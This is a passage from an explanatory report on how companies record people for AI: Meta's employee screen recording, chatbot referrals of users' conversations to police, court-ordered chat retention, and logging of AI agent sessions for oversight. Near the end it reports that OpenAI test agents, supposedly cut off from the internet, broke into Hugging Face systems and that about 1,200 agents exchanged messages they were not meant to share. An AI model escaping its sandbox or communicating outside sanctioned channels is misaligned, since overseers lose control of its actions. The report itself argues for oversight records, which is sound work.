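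One employee wrote that thousands of staff had opened tax and medical information on their work computers after Meta told them it would filter the data aggressively. Another saw no evidence of malicious access but was angry that the data "wasn't locked down as originally promised". Bosworth acknowledged that the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review.

Meta announced the suspension that day. The software was still recording in the afternoon, and the company said it needed time to stop the recording on every computer. Meta said it had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed the data. But to establish that nobody had, it would need complete records of who had opened the tables since April, and would have to check each person's reason.

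The programme was still suspended in September. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme resumed, but had not explained how it had used the data or whether it had trained a model on them. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found no change in the programme's status by October 28.

### How the programme's scope grew

Meta announced that it would use the recordings of employees to train AI when it began making them, so this use was not scope creep in itself. But work that employees already did, such as writing emails and filling in forms, now also produced training data. Employees objected openly but could not refuse.

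If the analysis of the log files was right, the company's security software underwent scope creep. Employers install such software to stop confidential data from leaking. Using it to supply training data would give it a second purpose that employees who had accepted monitoring for security would have had no reason to expect.

The programme also covered more people than the announcement suggested. Meta installed the software only on American employees' computers, but told staff elsewhere that the software would capture their emails and chats with any American colleague who had it switched on. People outside Meta could also appear in the recordings, such as when an employee opened a customer's complaint. Meta didn't need these people's words to teach a model how to use a menu, but the software captured them because they appeared on the screens it recorded.

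Incidental capture can still be unlawful in Europe. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB told Paul and Sterling that feeding employees' chats into an AI model was incompatible with the chats' purpose, which was work communication. Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main European regulator, that the tool's main purpose did not include collecting EU employees' data or recording what was on people's screens. This may help Meta argue that it wasn't monitoring Europeans, but it also weakens any claim that it needed their data. If Meta doesn't need their messages, it should find it easier to filter them out, or at least harder to justify keeping them.

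The exposure gave more people access to the data, although nobody had decided to do so. Koops would probably not call this function creep, because the programme was still doing the same thing. Access still went beyond what Meta had promised, and an employee whose medical details were open to colleagues would not care much whether a manager or a faulty permission was responsible. The cause matters for the remedy, because correct permissions would have prevented the exposure but would not have stopped Meta from recording Europeans' messages and training models on employees' work.

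Less is known about retention. Meta told staff that it would "dissociate" the recordings from information identifying the employee, and that it therefore couldn't find or delete one person's data. But a screenshot of someone's inbox can identify them even after their name is removed from the file, so the policy could leave employees recognisable in recordings they can't have deleted.

### Testing the promise of no other use

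In July, 26 employees sued Meta over how it chose people for the layoffs, and their complaint names the Model Capability Initiative. According to HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, the complaint alleges that Meta deployed the monitoring before announcing it under that name, and that the monitoring captured browser history, messages and in some cases voice, video and location. FindLaw describes a further allegation that Meta calculated productivity scores from such data, which would mean Meta broke its promise within weeks if it used the programme's recordings.

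Meta denies the claims. *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) quotes its statement that people made the decisions, "not AI". That doesn't quite settle the matter, because a person can look at a score before deciding. The dates favour Meta somewhat. It announced the layoffs two days after the programme and carried them out within a month, which left little time to collect useful data unless the recording had started earlier. If Meta had separated the recordings from people's identities, it also could not easily have used them to rank anyone.

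Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order to stop the dismissals, although he found "serious questions going to the merits", according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. He also ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected four employees whose visas it sponsored. In August he said the evidence so far did not persuade him that the employees were likely to win. He thought the claims probably belonged in arbitration, where the employees could ask for an independent audit of how Meta chose people (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). Arbitration is usually private, so the public may never learn what such an audit finds.

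The promise still had some value because it was specific enough for employees to say what would break it, and California's privacy law may give it some legal force. But employees can't complain about a breach until they discover it. Kaplan and colleagues could intercept the traffic from monitoring products and catch them sending data to advertisers. Nobody outside Meta can use that method to detect one internal system reading another's files.

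An outside auditor could check the promise by examining which people and programs had read the recordings and where any copies went. This would cost money and expose sensitive data to another reader, though the auditor could begin with the access records and open the recordings only if something looked wrong. The auditor would also have to look beyond this programme, because Meta had other data on its staff that the promise didn't cover, including counts of their AI use.

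### Taking data out of a trained model

Deleting the recordings would prevent Meta or anyone else from reading them or using them to train another model, but it would not undo any training already done. A large model consists of billions of numbers, and each training example slightly changes many of them. One employee's clicks are mixed with everyone else's, so no separate file in the model contains that person's share.

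Often this would be harmless, because a model can learn where currency menus tend to be without revealing anything about the employee who clicked on one. But models can also memorise text, especially text that appears many times in the training data. If the filters missed a password that an employee types every morning, the model could memorise it.

The most reliable way to remove the data's influence is to return to a version of the model saved before it was trained on them, then repeat the later training without them. This might be practical if Meta had used the recordings only near the end of training. If it had used them from the beginning, it would have to restart training from scratch. Researchers are also developing "machine unlearning", which adjusts a finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples, but proving that no trace remains is difficult. Removing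 one employee's influence by any of these methods would require finding that employee's recordings, which Meta said it could not do, so it would be easier for Meta to withdraw everyone's data than one person's.

Regulators can demand a cruder solution, which is to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models that it had developed with its users' photos. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board what should happen when a company develops a model with unlawfully processed personal data, a question that Mondaq's *DPC* summarises. The Board's opinion of December 2024 lets regulators order the company to erase the data or, in serious cases, the model. The threat of losing an expensive model should make companies more careful about what data they train it on. But a regulator first has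 to know which models a company trained on the data, and Meta has not said whether it has trained any on its recordings of employees.

### Other sources of workplace data

OpenAI has also sought records of real office work. In January 2026, it was reportedly asking contractors, through the training-data company Handshake AI, to upload presentations, spreadsheets and other work from previous jobs. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, reports that the contractors were told to remove confidential material first. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements* describes Meta's approach as more systematic and automated because it combined keystroke recording with screenshots.

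The contractors could read each file and choose whether to upload it, but their former employers and colleagues had no say. An old spreadsheet made for a client may contain the client's prices, and a contractor in a hurry may not recognise everything that is confidential. Meta recorded its own employees' work, so it largely avoided the problem of taking other firms' documents, but it had far less control over what appeared on the screen.

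Companies can avoid much of this by paying people to perform tasks with invented data on dedicated computers. An expense form for a fictional trip has the same menus as a real one. But people doing staged tasks may not make the same mistakes or handle as many interruptions as they would in a real job, and Meta presumably wanted its training data to include those too. A sensible compromise would be to use invented tasks for basic skills and ask for volunteers when the training requires real work.

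Meta says it would make the programme optional, which would meet the most obvious objection to it. Some employees might still volunteer because they feared that refusing would look bad after the layoffs. Volunteers' screens would also show messages from colleagues, so Meta would need to filter those out or get the colleagues' agreement.

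## Chatbot safety monitoring and referral to the police

People tell chatbots things they would be unlikely to type on a work computer. The companies that run the chatbots store these conversations and screen them for signs of danger. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) calls it "proactive referral" when a company hands private conversations with an AI to a state authority on its own initiative. The term excludes responses to warrants, where the police already suspect someone, and reports about public posts, which people write for others to read.

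### From a conversation to a criminal charge

Cheon and colleagues divide the process into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. A case in Florida went through all five within days. According to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), a woman told Anthropic's chatbot Claude on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun.

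At the conversation stage, the woman wrote to a program, which used her words to produce a reply. Cheon and colleagues treat this use as the baseline and ask a company to justify every other use. They acknowledge that the baseline is their own moral choice rather than a norm they observed among users.

At the detection stage, Anthropic's software scanned the same words for what investigators described as key phrases and potentially threatening content. The software had now flagged the conversation, but nothing had left the company yet.

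A human team then read her statements because they were severe. This was probably the first time a person had seen them. The reviewers had to decide whether to tell anyone, which is a different task from answering her.

The referral sent the information to another new recipient, an agency that could send deputies to her door. Claude could reply to her without identifying her, but the police can't act on a threat unless they can find the person who made it, so a referral may include account details as well as the text.

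At the last stage, the purpose moved from preventing harm to punishing it. Deputies arrested the woman at home, and court records show a felony charge dated September 30 for a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. She could face up to 15 years in prison, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). The court set her arraignment for November 2.

The sheriff said she later described using AI like a "diary". This matters legally because the Florida statute covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, and a diary normally has no other reader. A prosecutor could reply that Anthropic's staff can read conversations with Claude. If a court accepted that argument, the safety monitoring would have provided the reader needed to make her words a crime. Cheon and colleagues argue that a good reason for passing on a conversation isn't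 automatically a good reason for punishing someone for it, but they don't settle the legal question.

On paper, the referral was not scope creep. Since October 2025, Anthropic's terms of service have allowed it to report users' inputs to law enforcement at its "sole discretion", and its privacy policy allows sharing to prevent serious harm to people or property. The purpose was broad from the start, as in the "inverted function creep" that Bits of Freedom described, although people who use Claude as a diary have probably not read either document.

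### The account OpenAI did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether its owner had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother and stepbrother, an educational assistant and five students aged 11 to 13, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

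OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. The ban did not stop the killer from using a second account. OpenAI discovered that account after her name became public and gave it to the police.

Monitoring had detected the conversations, and a person had read them eight months before the attack. If anything failed, it was the decision not to refer them to the police. Screening more conversations would therefore not have changed the outcome, but a lower threshold for referral might have. Nobody can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented the attack the following February.

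British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on September 21, 2026. It wants the company to pay the province's recovery costs and the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The complaint, which draws on newspaper reporting and whistleblowers, alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders did not act. This allegation and O'Leary's account could both be true, since staff may have thought the threshold was wrong. OpenAI called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it remained committed to working with governments and law enforcement.

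More than 30 victims' families and survivors had already filed their own suits in California. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

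It makes some sense for OpenAI to give the police data that it withholds from the province, because the police are investigating a crime while the province is seeking money from the company. But withholding the data also prevents the public from judging whether the reviewers made a reasonable mistake or ignored an obvious threat, and most of the argument about where to set the threshold depends on which it was.

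### How OpenAI's threshold moved

OpenAI described its practice in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post dated August 26, 2025. A small team would review the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and the company "may refer" a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI would not refer cases of self-harm, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. These sentences appeared in the middle of a long post about users in distress, and Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that people were incensed when they noticed them. O'Leary's letter shows that reviewers were already weighing referrals in June, two months before the post.

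Some months before February 2026, OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. O'Leary wrote that the criteria could now be met by users who don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that if OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge account today, it would refer it to the police.

OpenAI published the new rule in full on April 28, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company now says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It adds that there may be a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence" even when the user has not mentioned a time or a victim. A potential risk is a weaker condition than a threat. The word "imminent" appears in every version of the rule, but it now covers cases where no time has been given.

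According to the post, staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, and a small number of cases go on to a longer investigation. Reading the context should reduce mistakes, because a line of dialogue from a crime novel looks alarming by itself. It also means that one alarming message can lead a reviewer to read other things the user wrote.

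OpenAI's looser criteria for referral are a form of scope creep, since conversations that would once have stayed inside the company now go to the police. OpenAI acknowledged the change and gave a reason for it, as Koops asks operators to do. However, users could learn about the new criteria only after people had died, and the company's privacy policy still doesn't mention the criteria.

### More than 200 referrals

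OpenAI published its figure for July to September 2026 on October 30. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. Without an earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell how much the looser criteria increased referrals.

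Governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI would make more than 400 referrals in six months, over twice as many as both kinds of request together. This comparison is rough because the periods differ and one request may concern several people, but it suggests that OpenAI may now initiate the disclosure of ChatGPT conversations in criminal matters more often than the police do.

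People outside the chatbot companies cannot see most cases in which a conversation reaches the police. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts the conversation behind the Florida arrest as at least the third to do so since August.

OpenAI supported its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots with links to two news stories. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities say that for two months he used ChatGPT to talk about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

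His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, limiting the data passed on could hurt the person the limit was supposed to protect. "I would do it tonight" could be a real plan or a line in a story, depending on what the chatbot had asked. Minimising the data in a referral should therefore mean leaving out unrelated conversations but keeping both sides of the relevant one.

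OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Neither step involves the police. The Tumbler Ridge case shows the weakness of relying on these steps alone, because a person can open another account.

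### What six companies tell their users

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI to find out what users could learn in advance. They assessed the documents against eight criteria, based partly on American rules that let doctors, psychotherapists and communications providers break confidentiality to prevent harm.

Four criteria concern the decision to refer. The harm should be serious and imminent, the target should be identifiable, and a person should decide based on facts in the conversation, using factors that the company has published. Two more concern the referral, which should go to a suitable recipient and contain no more information than necessary. Under the seventh, the state should separately control any use of the conversation to punish the user. Under the eighth, the company should explain its procedure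 in advance and tell the user about a referral once the danger has passed.

Cheon and colleagues require serious harm and human review for every referral to the police. They would allow exceptions to the requirements of imminence and an identifiable target if someone had made concrete preparations, such as buying a gun for an attack. They recommend telling the user afterwards but don't require it.

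Three of the study's authors evaluated six companies. They left out the seventh criterion, which no company can meet, and split the eighth into notice before and notice after. That gave eight judgments per company, or 48 in total. All three evaluators agreed on 41, and two of the three agreed on each of the other seven.

| Company | Stated grounds for disclosure | Stated role of people in the decision | Information it may pass on |
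|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff review the case first | Personal data, including use of the service |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to people or property, or its own discretion | None stated | Inputs, outputs, actions and possibly more |
| Microsoft | Emergencies threatening life or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | None stated | "Limited information", which may include content |
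| Meta | A list of situations from emergencies to fraud | Staff may read chats, with no stated link to referral | Not specified |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Staff may read chats, with no stated link to referral | "Personal information" |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property or personal safety | Staff may read chats, with no stated link to referral | Inputs and outputs |

Google and xAI did not name the police as a recipient in these provisions. Only OpenAI described the path from detection to referral. No company said which facts trigger a referral, and none required an identifiable target.

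None of the six companies promised to tell users after voluntarily referring them to the police, although five have a policy of telling users when a government requests their data. The Florida woman learned of her referral when deputies came to her home, but a user may never find out if the police decide they are harmless without contacting them.

OpenAI's good result depends on which of its documents takes priority. Its safety post describes a narrow rule, while its privacy policy lets it share data with governments to protect property or respond to violations of its terms. The evaluators first gave priority to the broad policy and found that no company limited referral to dangers to life. They then decided that the more specific document should take priority and judged seven of the 48 items again. Changing the method after a first round of results is a weakness, though the study reports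 the outcome under both readings. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence to its privacy policy.

The study also can't show what companies do in practice. Anthropic doesn't promise human review in its documents, yet the Florida investigators described it. Microsoft's answer about emergencies covers the whole company and may not have been written with its chatbot in mind. And the scores won't persuade people who don't accept the choice of criteria.

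OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact whom it may notify about a risk of self-harm. It says that trained people review every alert and that the alert contains no transcript. Companies could publish similar details about their reports to the police.

### The case for warning and the case for silence

A therapist in California who learns that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The rule comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 court case, and the legal scholar Lior has proposed a narrow version for AI companies. The moral argument is that a company employee who reads a credible plan to kill someone and keeps quiet puts the planner's privacy ahead of the victim's life. American law permits communications providers to disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require them to.

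The comparison with therapists has limits. A therapist has usually met the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and can arrange another appointment. A reviewer at a chatbot company sees text from a stranger and may not know whether it is a plan, a joke or a scene from a novel. The therapist also has a duty of confidentiality, so the duty to warn is an exception to a strong rule. Chatbot companies have no such duty, so their users start with less protection.

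Reporting someone to the police when they have only confided a thought can do serious harm, even if no charge follows. An armed officer may arrive at the home of a person in crisis. Other people may hear about it and stop asking for help, though Cheon and colleagues concede that the evidence for this is indirect. That evidence includes findings that people looked up fewer sensitive topics on Wikipedia after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, and that some patients hide suicidal thoughts from doctors because they fear coercion. It seems plausible that chatbot users would react similarly, and if they did, the company would lose the chance to direct them to help.

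The share of flagged users at risk of a mistaken police report depends on how rare real attackers are. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. Software flags 90 percent of the planners and only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 90 planners and about 100,000 harmless people, so about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they refer 80 percent of the planners and 0.5 percent of the harmless users. The police receive 72 correct reports and 500 mistaken ones, so about seven out of eight people they investigate have planned nothing, even though the reviewers correctly cleared 99,500 of the 100,000 harmless users.

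Suppose the company loosens its threshold after an attack it failed to report. The reviewers now catch 90 percent of the flagged planners but also refer 2 percent of the harmless users. The police receive reports on nine more planners and 1,500 more innocent people, or about 167 innocent people for each additional planner. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the police respond. Making 167 unnecessary but polite visits may be justified if it finds one more person who is planning to kill, but arrests would be much harder to defend.

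OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter suggest that its actual reviewers are far more selective than these invented ones. But we can't tell from the low number how many referrals were right, so the company's promised report should include outcomes.

Lawsuits will probably push companies towards reporting more. If a user kills someone, the victim's family can sue and newspapers will cover it, whereas someone the police visit because of a mistaken report may not even learn which company made it. OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting before British Columbia sued, so this pressure isn't the only cause, but it makes a return to the stricter criteria unlikely.

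The best way to reduce the conflict is to separate prevention from punishment. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge should review a referred conversation before the state can use it to punish the user for the conversation itself. They model this on an American law that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients. Prosecutors could still use the conversation in the ordinary way as evidence of another crime. Under the proposal, deputies could still have gone to the Florida woman's home and checked whether she was dangerous. But before the state could prosecute her for what she wrote, a judge would have considered whether she had done anything beyond writing to Claude. This wouldn't spare her the visit, but it would make a mistaken report less harmful, so reporting in doubtful cases would be easier to justify.

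### The order to keep deleted chats

Companies can screen and refer only the conversations they have, so deleting chats gives users some protection. In 2025 a court suspended that protection for most ChatGPT users as part of a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles and feared that users who had obtained articles this way would delete the chats.

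On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, but had to keep them until the court said otherwise. The order covered free and paid personal accounts and many business users of OpenAI's programming interface. It did not cover the enterprise and education versions of ChatGPT, or businesses whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing.

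OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved under the order and continue saving chats from accounts that the publishers had identified.

The publishers then sought to read a sample. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had proposed searching the sample itself and producing only the relevant conversations, since nearly all of the chats would have nothing to do with the case. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. That earlier order had extended how long OpenAI kept user data, and the new one also expanded who could read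 it.

A protective order limits what the publishers' lawyers and experts can do with the sample, and they have no interest in finding out who wrote a particular chat. But a chat, like Meta's screenshots, can identify someone without naming them, for example if a person asking for help with a divorce mentions a small town, an unusual job and the ages of three children.

The courts had a legitimate reason for both orders, because a company shouldn't be able to destroy evidence by following its usual deletion schedule. But no privacy policy could have prevented either order, since a promise to delete a chat after 30 days holds only if no court intervenes in that time. Businesses with zero-retention contracts were safer because OpenAI had none of their chats to preserve.

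## Records kept to oversee AI systems

Storing no chats also has a drawback, because investigators then have nothing to consult when an AI system causes harm. Records matter more as AI agents do more of the work. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, which engineers then approved. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that the usual record of a code change lists an author but not the model that wrote the code, the tools it used or the person who checked it.

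Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a log for every agent session. It would contain the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning and replies, and each use of other software. When the work is finished, a signed statement would link the log to the result and give the start and end times and the accountable person's login or email address. They don't report any use of the scheme. The log is meant for overseeing agents, but nearly every entry would also describe the person using one.

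### One coding session

Suppose Marta, a developer at an online shop, asks an agent to stop customers from retrying a failed payment more than five times. Her employer has told staff that it logs agent sessions to investigate accidents. This is an invented log of her afternoon.

| Time | Entry in the log | What an investigator needs | What a manager could misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Marta describes the task | What she asked for | That she needed help with a task the manager thinks is easy |
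| 14:03 | She pastes in a complaint with a customer's name and address | That the agent received customer data | A minor breach of policy, saved up for later |
| 14:05 | The agent opens a file containing the live database's password | Which file it opened | Little |
| 14:09 | The agent asks to run a clean-up script, and Marta approves after four seconds | The exact request, the approval and the delay | A ranking of developers by how long they take to approve |
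| 14:10 | The script deletes 1,200 orders | Which database it changed | A count of errors under Marta's name |
| 14:12 | Marta writes that she thought it was the test copy, and that she has been up since four with her sick son | That she mistook the database | Her tiredness and her family life |
| 14:40 | She restores the orders from a backup | How long the repair took | How little else she finished that afternoon |

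The investigator mainly needs to find out whether the agent told Marta in its request that the script would run on the live database. If it did, she made a mistake; if it didn't, the tool needs changing, and any of her colleagues could have done the same. The investigator can't learn this from the finished code, which contains only the new payment rule.

The investigator could do without the customer's address. Marta's tiredness may have contributed to the accident, but the investigator could ask her about it.

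The four-second delay is harder to deal with because both readers want the same number. An investigator might conclude that the agent asks for permission too often. If it asks 60 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read properly, Marta would need half an hour a day for approvals, so she will probably start skimming. A manager might reprimand the developers with the shortest delays. They would soon learn to wait ten seconds before clicking, and the log would then record careful checks that never took place. The company has to restrict what people do with the number, since removing data from the log can't solve this problem. Enforcing that restriction may be difficult when other employers already rate staff by their use of AI.

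### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor how it operates.

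Providers must keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a set of unfinished compliance notes. The notes also list the identity of the people overseeing the system among the things every log must contain. Under the Act, logs must identify the people who verify results only if the system recognises people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A company that reads the law this broadly will collect names it has no duty to collect.

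The EU has postponed all of these duties. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, they apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and evaluating workers, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

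Marta's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so her employer could decide what to log. But if the employer used another AI system to score her performance from those logs, that system would probably count as high-risk and would need its own logs.

Like the American rules for truck logs, the AI Act sets a minimum retention period but no maximum, although the GDPR still limits how long an organisation may keep personal data. Article 12 covers events relevant to its three purposes, which need not include the full text of everything a user typed.

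The Act is stricter about the sensitive data needed to detect bias. For example, checking whether a hiring system rejects more applicants of one ethnic origin requires knowing the applicants' ethnic origin. Article 10(5) originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose. The July regulation replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which already applies. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

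Under Article 4a, organisations may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit reuse by technical means, control and document access, and not pass the data to anyone else. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. More organisations can now process sensitive data, but the legislature made the change openly and kept the purpose narrow. Article 4a seems a better model for oversight data than Article 19 because it requires deletion.

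### Accountability capture

Keeping records of work can change the work. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, base their account of this on a 1993 paper by the information scholar Philip Agre. Agre used "capture" to mean reorganising work so that computers can track it. Accountability capture is the same process when the aim is to hold an organisation to account for its algorithmic systems, together with the side effects. Agre divided capture into five phases, which Marta's employer might go through as follows:

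1. Analysis: the company studies how developers use agents and divides the work into units, such as instructions, commands and approvals.
2. Articulation: it decides how the units may fit together, which Agre called a "grammar of action". For example, an agent may change the live database only after a named person approves the command.
3. Imposition: it makes developers work this way, by instructing them and by blocking other ways of changing the database.
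4. Instrumentation: it installs software to record each unit, and developers begin to work with the record in mind.
5. Elaboration: it stores and analyses the records, and perhaps merges them with others.

A secondary use would usually begin in the fifth phase, but the earlier phases make it possible. For example, a manager had no approval times to rank until the company required a named approval for each command.

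Attempts to evade a record can also lead an employer to collect more data. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of "coffee badging", in which employees who must work at the office swipe their badges, stay briefly and leave. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. An employer can't enforce such a rule with a record of arrivals alone, so it has to record departures too.

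Chappidi and colleagues also surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 percent said that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Fifty-eight percent said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of them thought the changes were positive. One respondent said that employees now took documentation more seriously.

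However, 23 percent said that staff had resisted or evaded the record-keeping. One respondent described people who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and reversed the changes after the audit. Nearly half (47 percent) said that their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, but only 18 percent agreed that reuse of the data was a concern.

Chappidi and colleagues take this last figure as a sign that organisations may not have thought enough about reuse. That is plausible, but some respondents may have worked under good safeguards, and some employers may have announced from the start that they would monitor staff. At least one respondent was confused about the law, believing that the GDPR and other rules demanded "endless retention of business activity records", which is close to the opposite of what the GDPR requires.

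The survey can't show how common any of this is. Chappidi and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and most had no more than five years' experience. Each respondent described their own organisation, and nobody checked the answers. Even with a random sample of 100 people, the 23 percent would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Respondents also described algorithmic systems in general, including software for purchasing and logistics, so developers might react differently to the logging of AI agents.

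### What AI companies keep

AI companies monitor the agents they sell. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer's desktop, and then analysed a large sample of conversations in which it did so, to look for harms nobody had predicted. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes this analysis and who could read the conversations. A few designated members of the safety team may use a secure environment to read conversations flagged as violations of Anthropic's rules. A small number of employees also have access for limited purposes such as auditing safety systems. The analysis excludes customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to store their data.

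How long a company keeps data depends partly on what else it wants the data for. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' new chats and coding sessions for up to five years if users allowed it to train models on them, and generally for 30 days if they did not. For users who agreed, the maximum period became about sixty times longer, for a purpose unrelated to overseeing the AI. Anthropic could also keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years, and their safety scores for up to seven.

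When an AI company's engineers use its agents, the company is also recording its employees. If an engineer complains to an agent about a colleague, the complaint is recorded in a log that belongs to their employer. The company therefore has the same reasons as Marta's to keep the logs from whoever assesses the engineers' performance.

Records of tests usually contain much less about people, because the agents work on set tasks without a customer or colleague giving instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests of their hacking skills. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages they were not supposed to share. The reviewers could establish this because OpenAI let them read some of the transcripts.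 These records may still contain personal data, since the agents could have copied whatever they found at Hugging Face.

### The case for keeping more

Once an agent's session ends, investigators depend on the log because they cannot ask the agent to explain what it did, as they could ask a developer about faulty code a month later. Repeating the request may not help either, because an agent can take a different path each time, as Kainan and Hershman note.

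Some misuse becomes visible only in a large collection of records. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that used Claude to generate keywords for manipulating search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found the network through similarities between the conversations. A company that kept only suspicious-looking conversations would probably have missed it.

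Deleting data to protect privacy can make a system harder to oversee. Chappidi and colleagues mention a face recognition system used by South Wales Police, which deleted the images of people it did not recognise. The deletion protected those people's privacy but hindered an assessment of whether the system treated groups fairly.

A full log can also protect the user. If the agent never told Marta that its script would run on the live database, the log is her best defence against a manager who blames her.

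These are good reasons to record a lot, but they don't require a company to keep everything for years or let many people read it. An investigator needs a complete record of the few sessions that went wrong, and until the company identifies those sessions, it has to protect the records of all the others too.

### Redaction, deletion and separate access

Software can remove some personal data before it writes the log. In Marta's session, it could replace the customer's address with "customer address 1" and the password with "live database password". The investigator would still learn that the agent had opened a file containing the password.

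*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that runs on the user's own computer, checks what an agent sends and receives for sensitive data, and can block a transfer. This protects the user better than redacting a log afterwards, because blocked data never reach the outside service.

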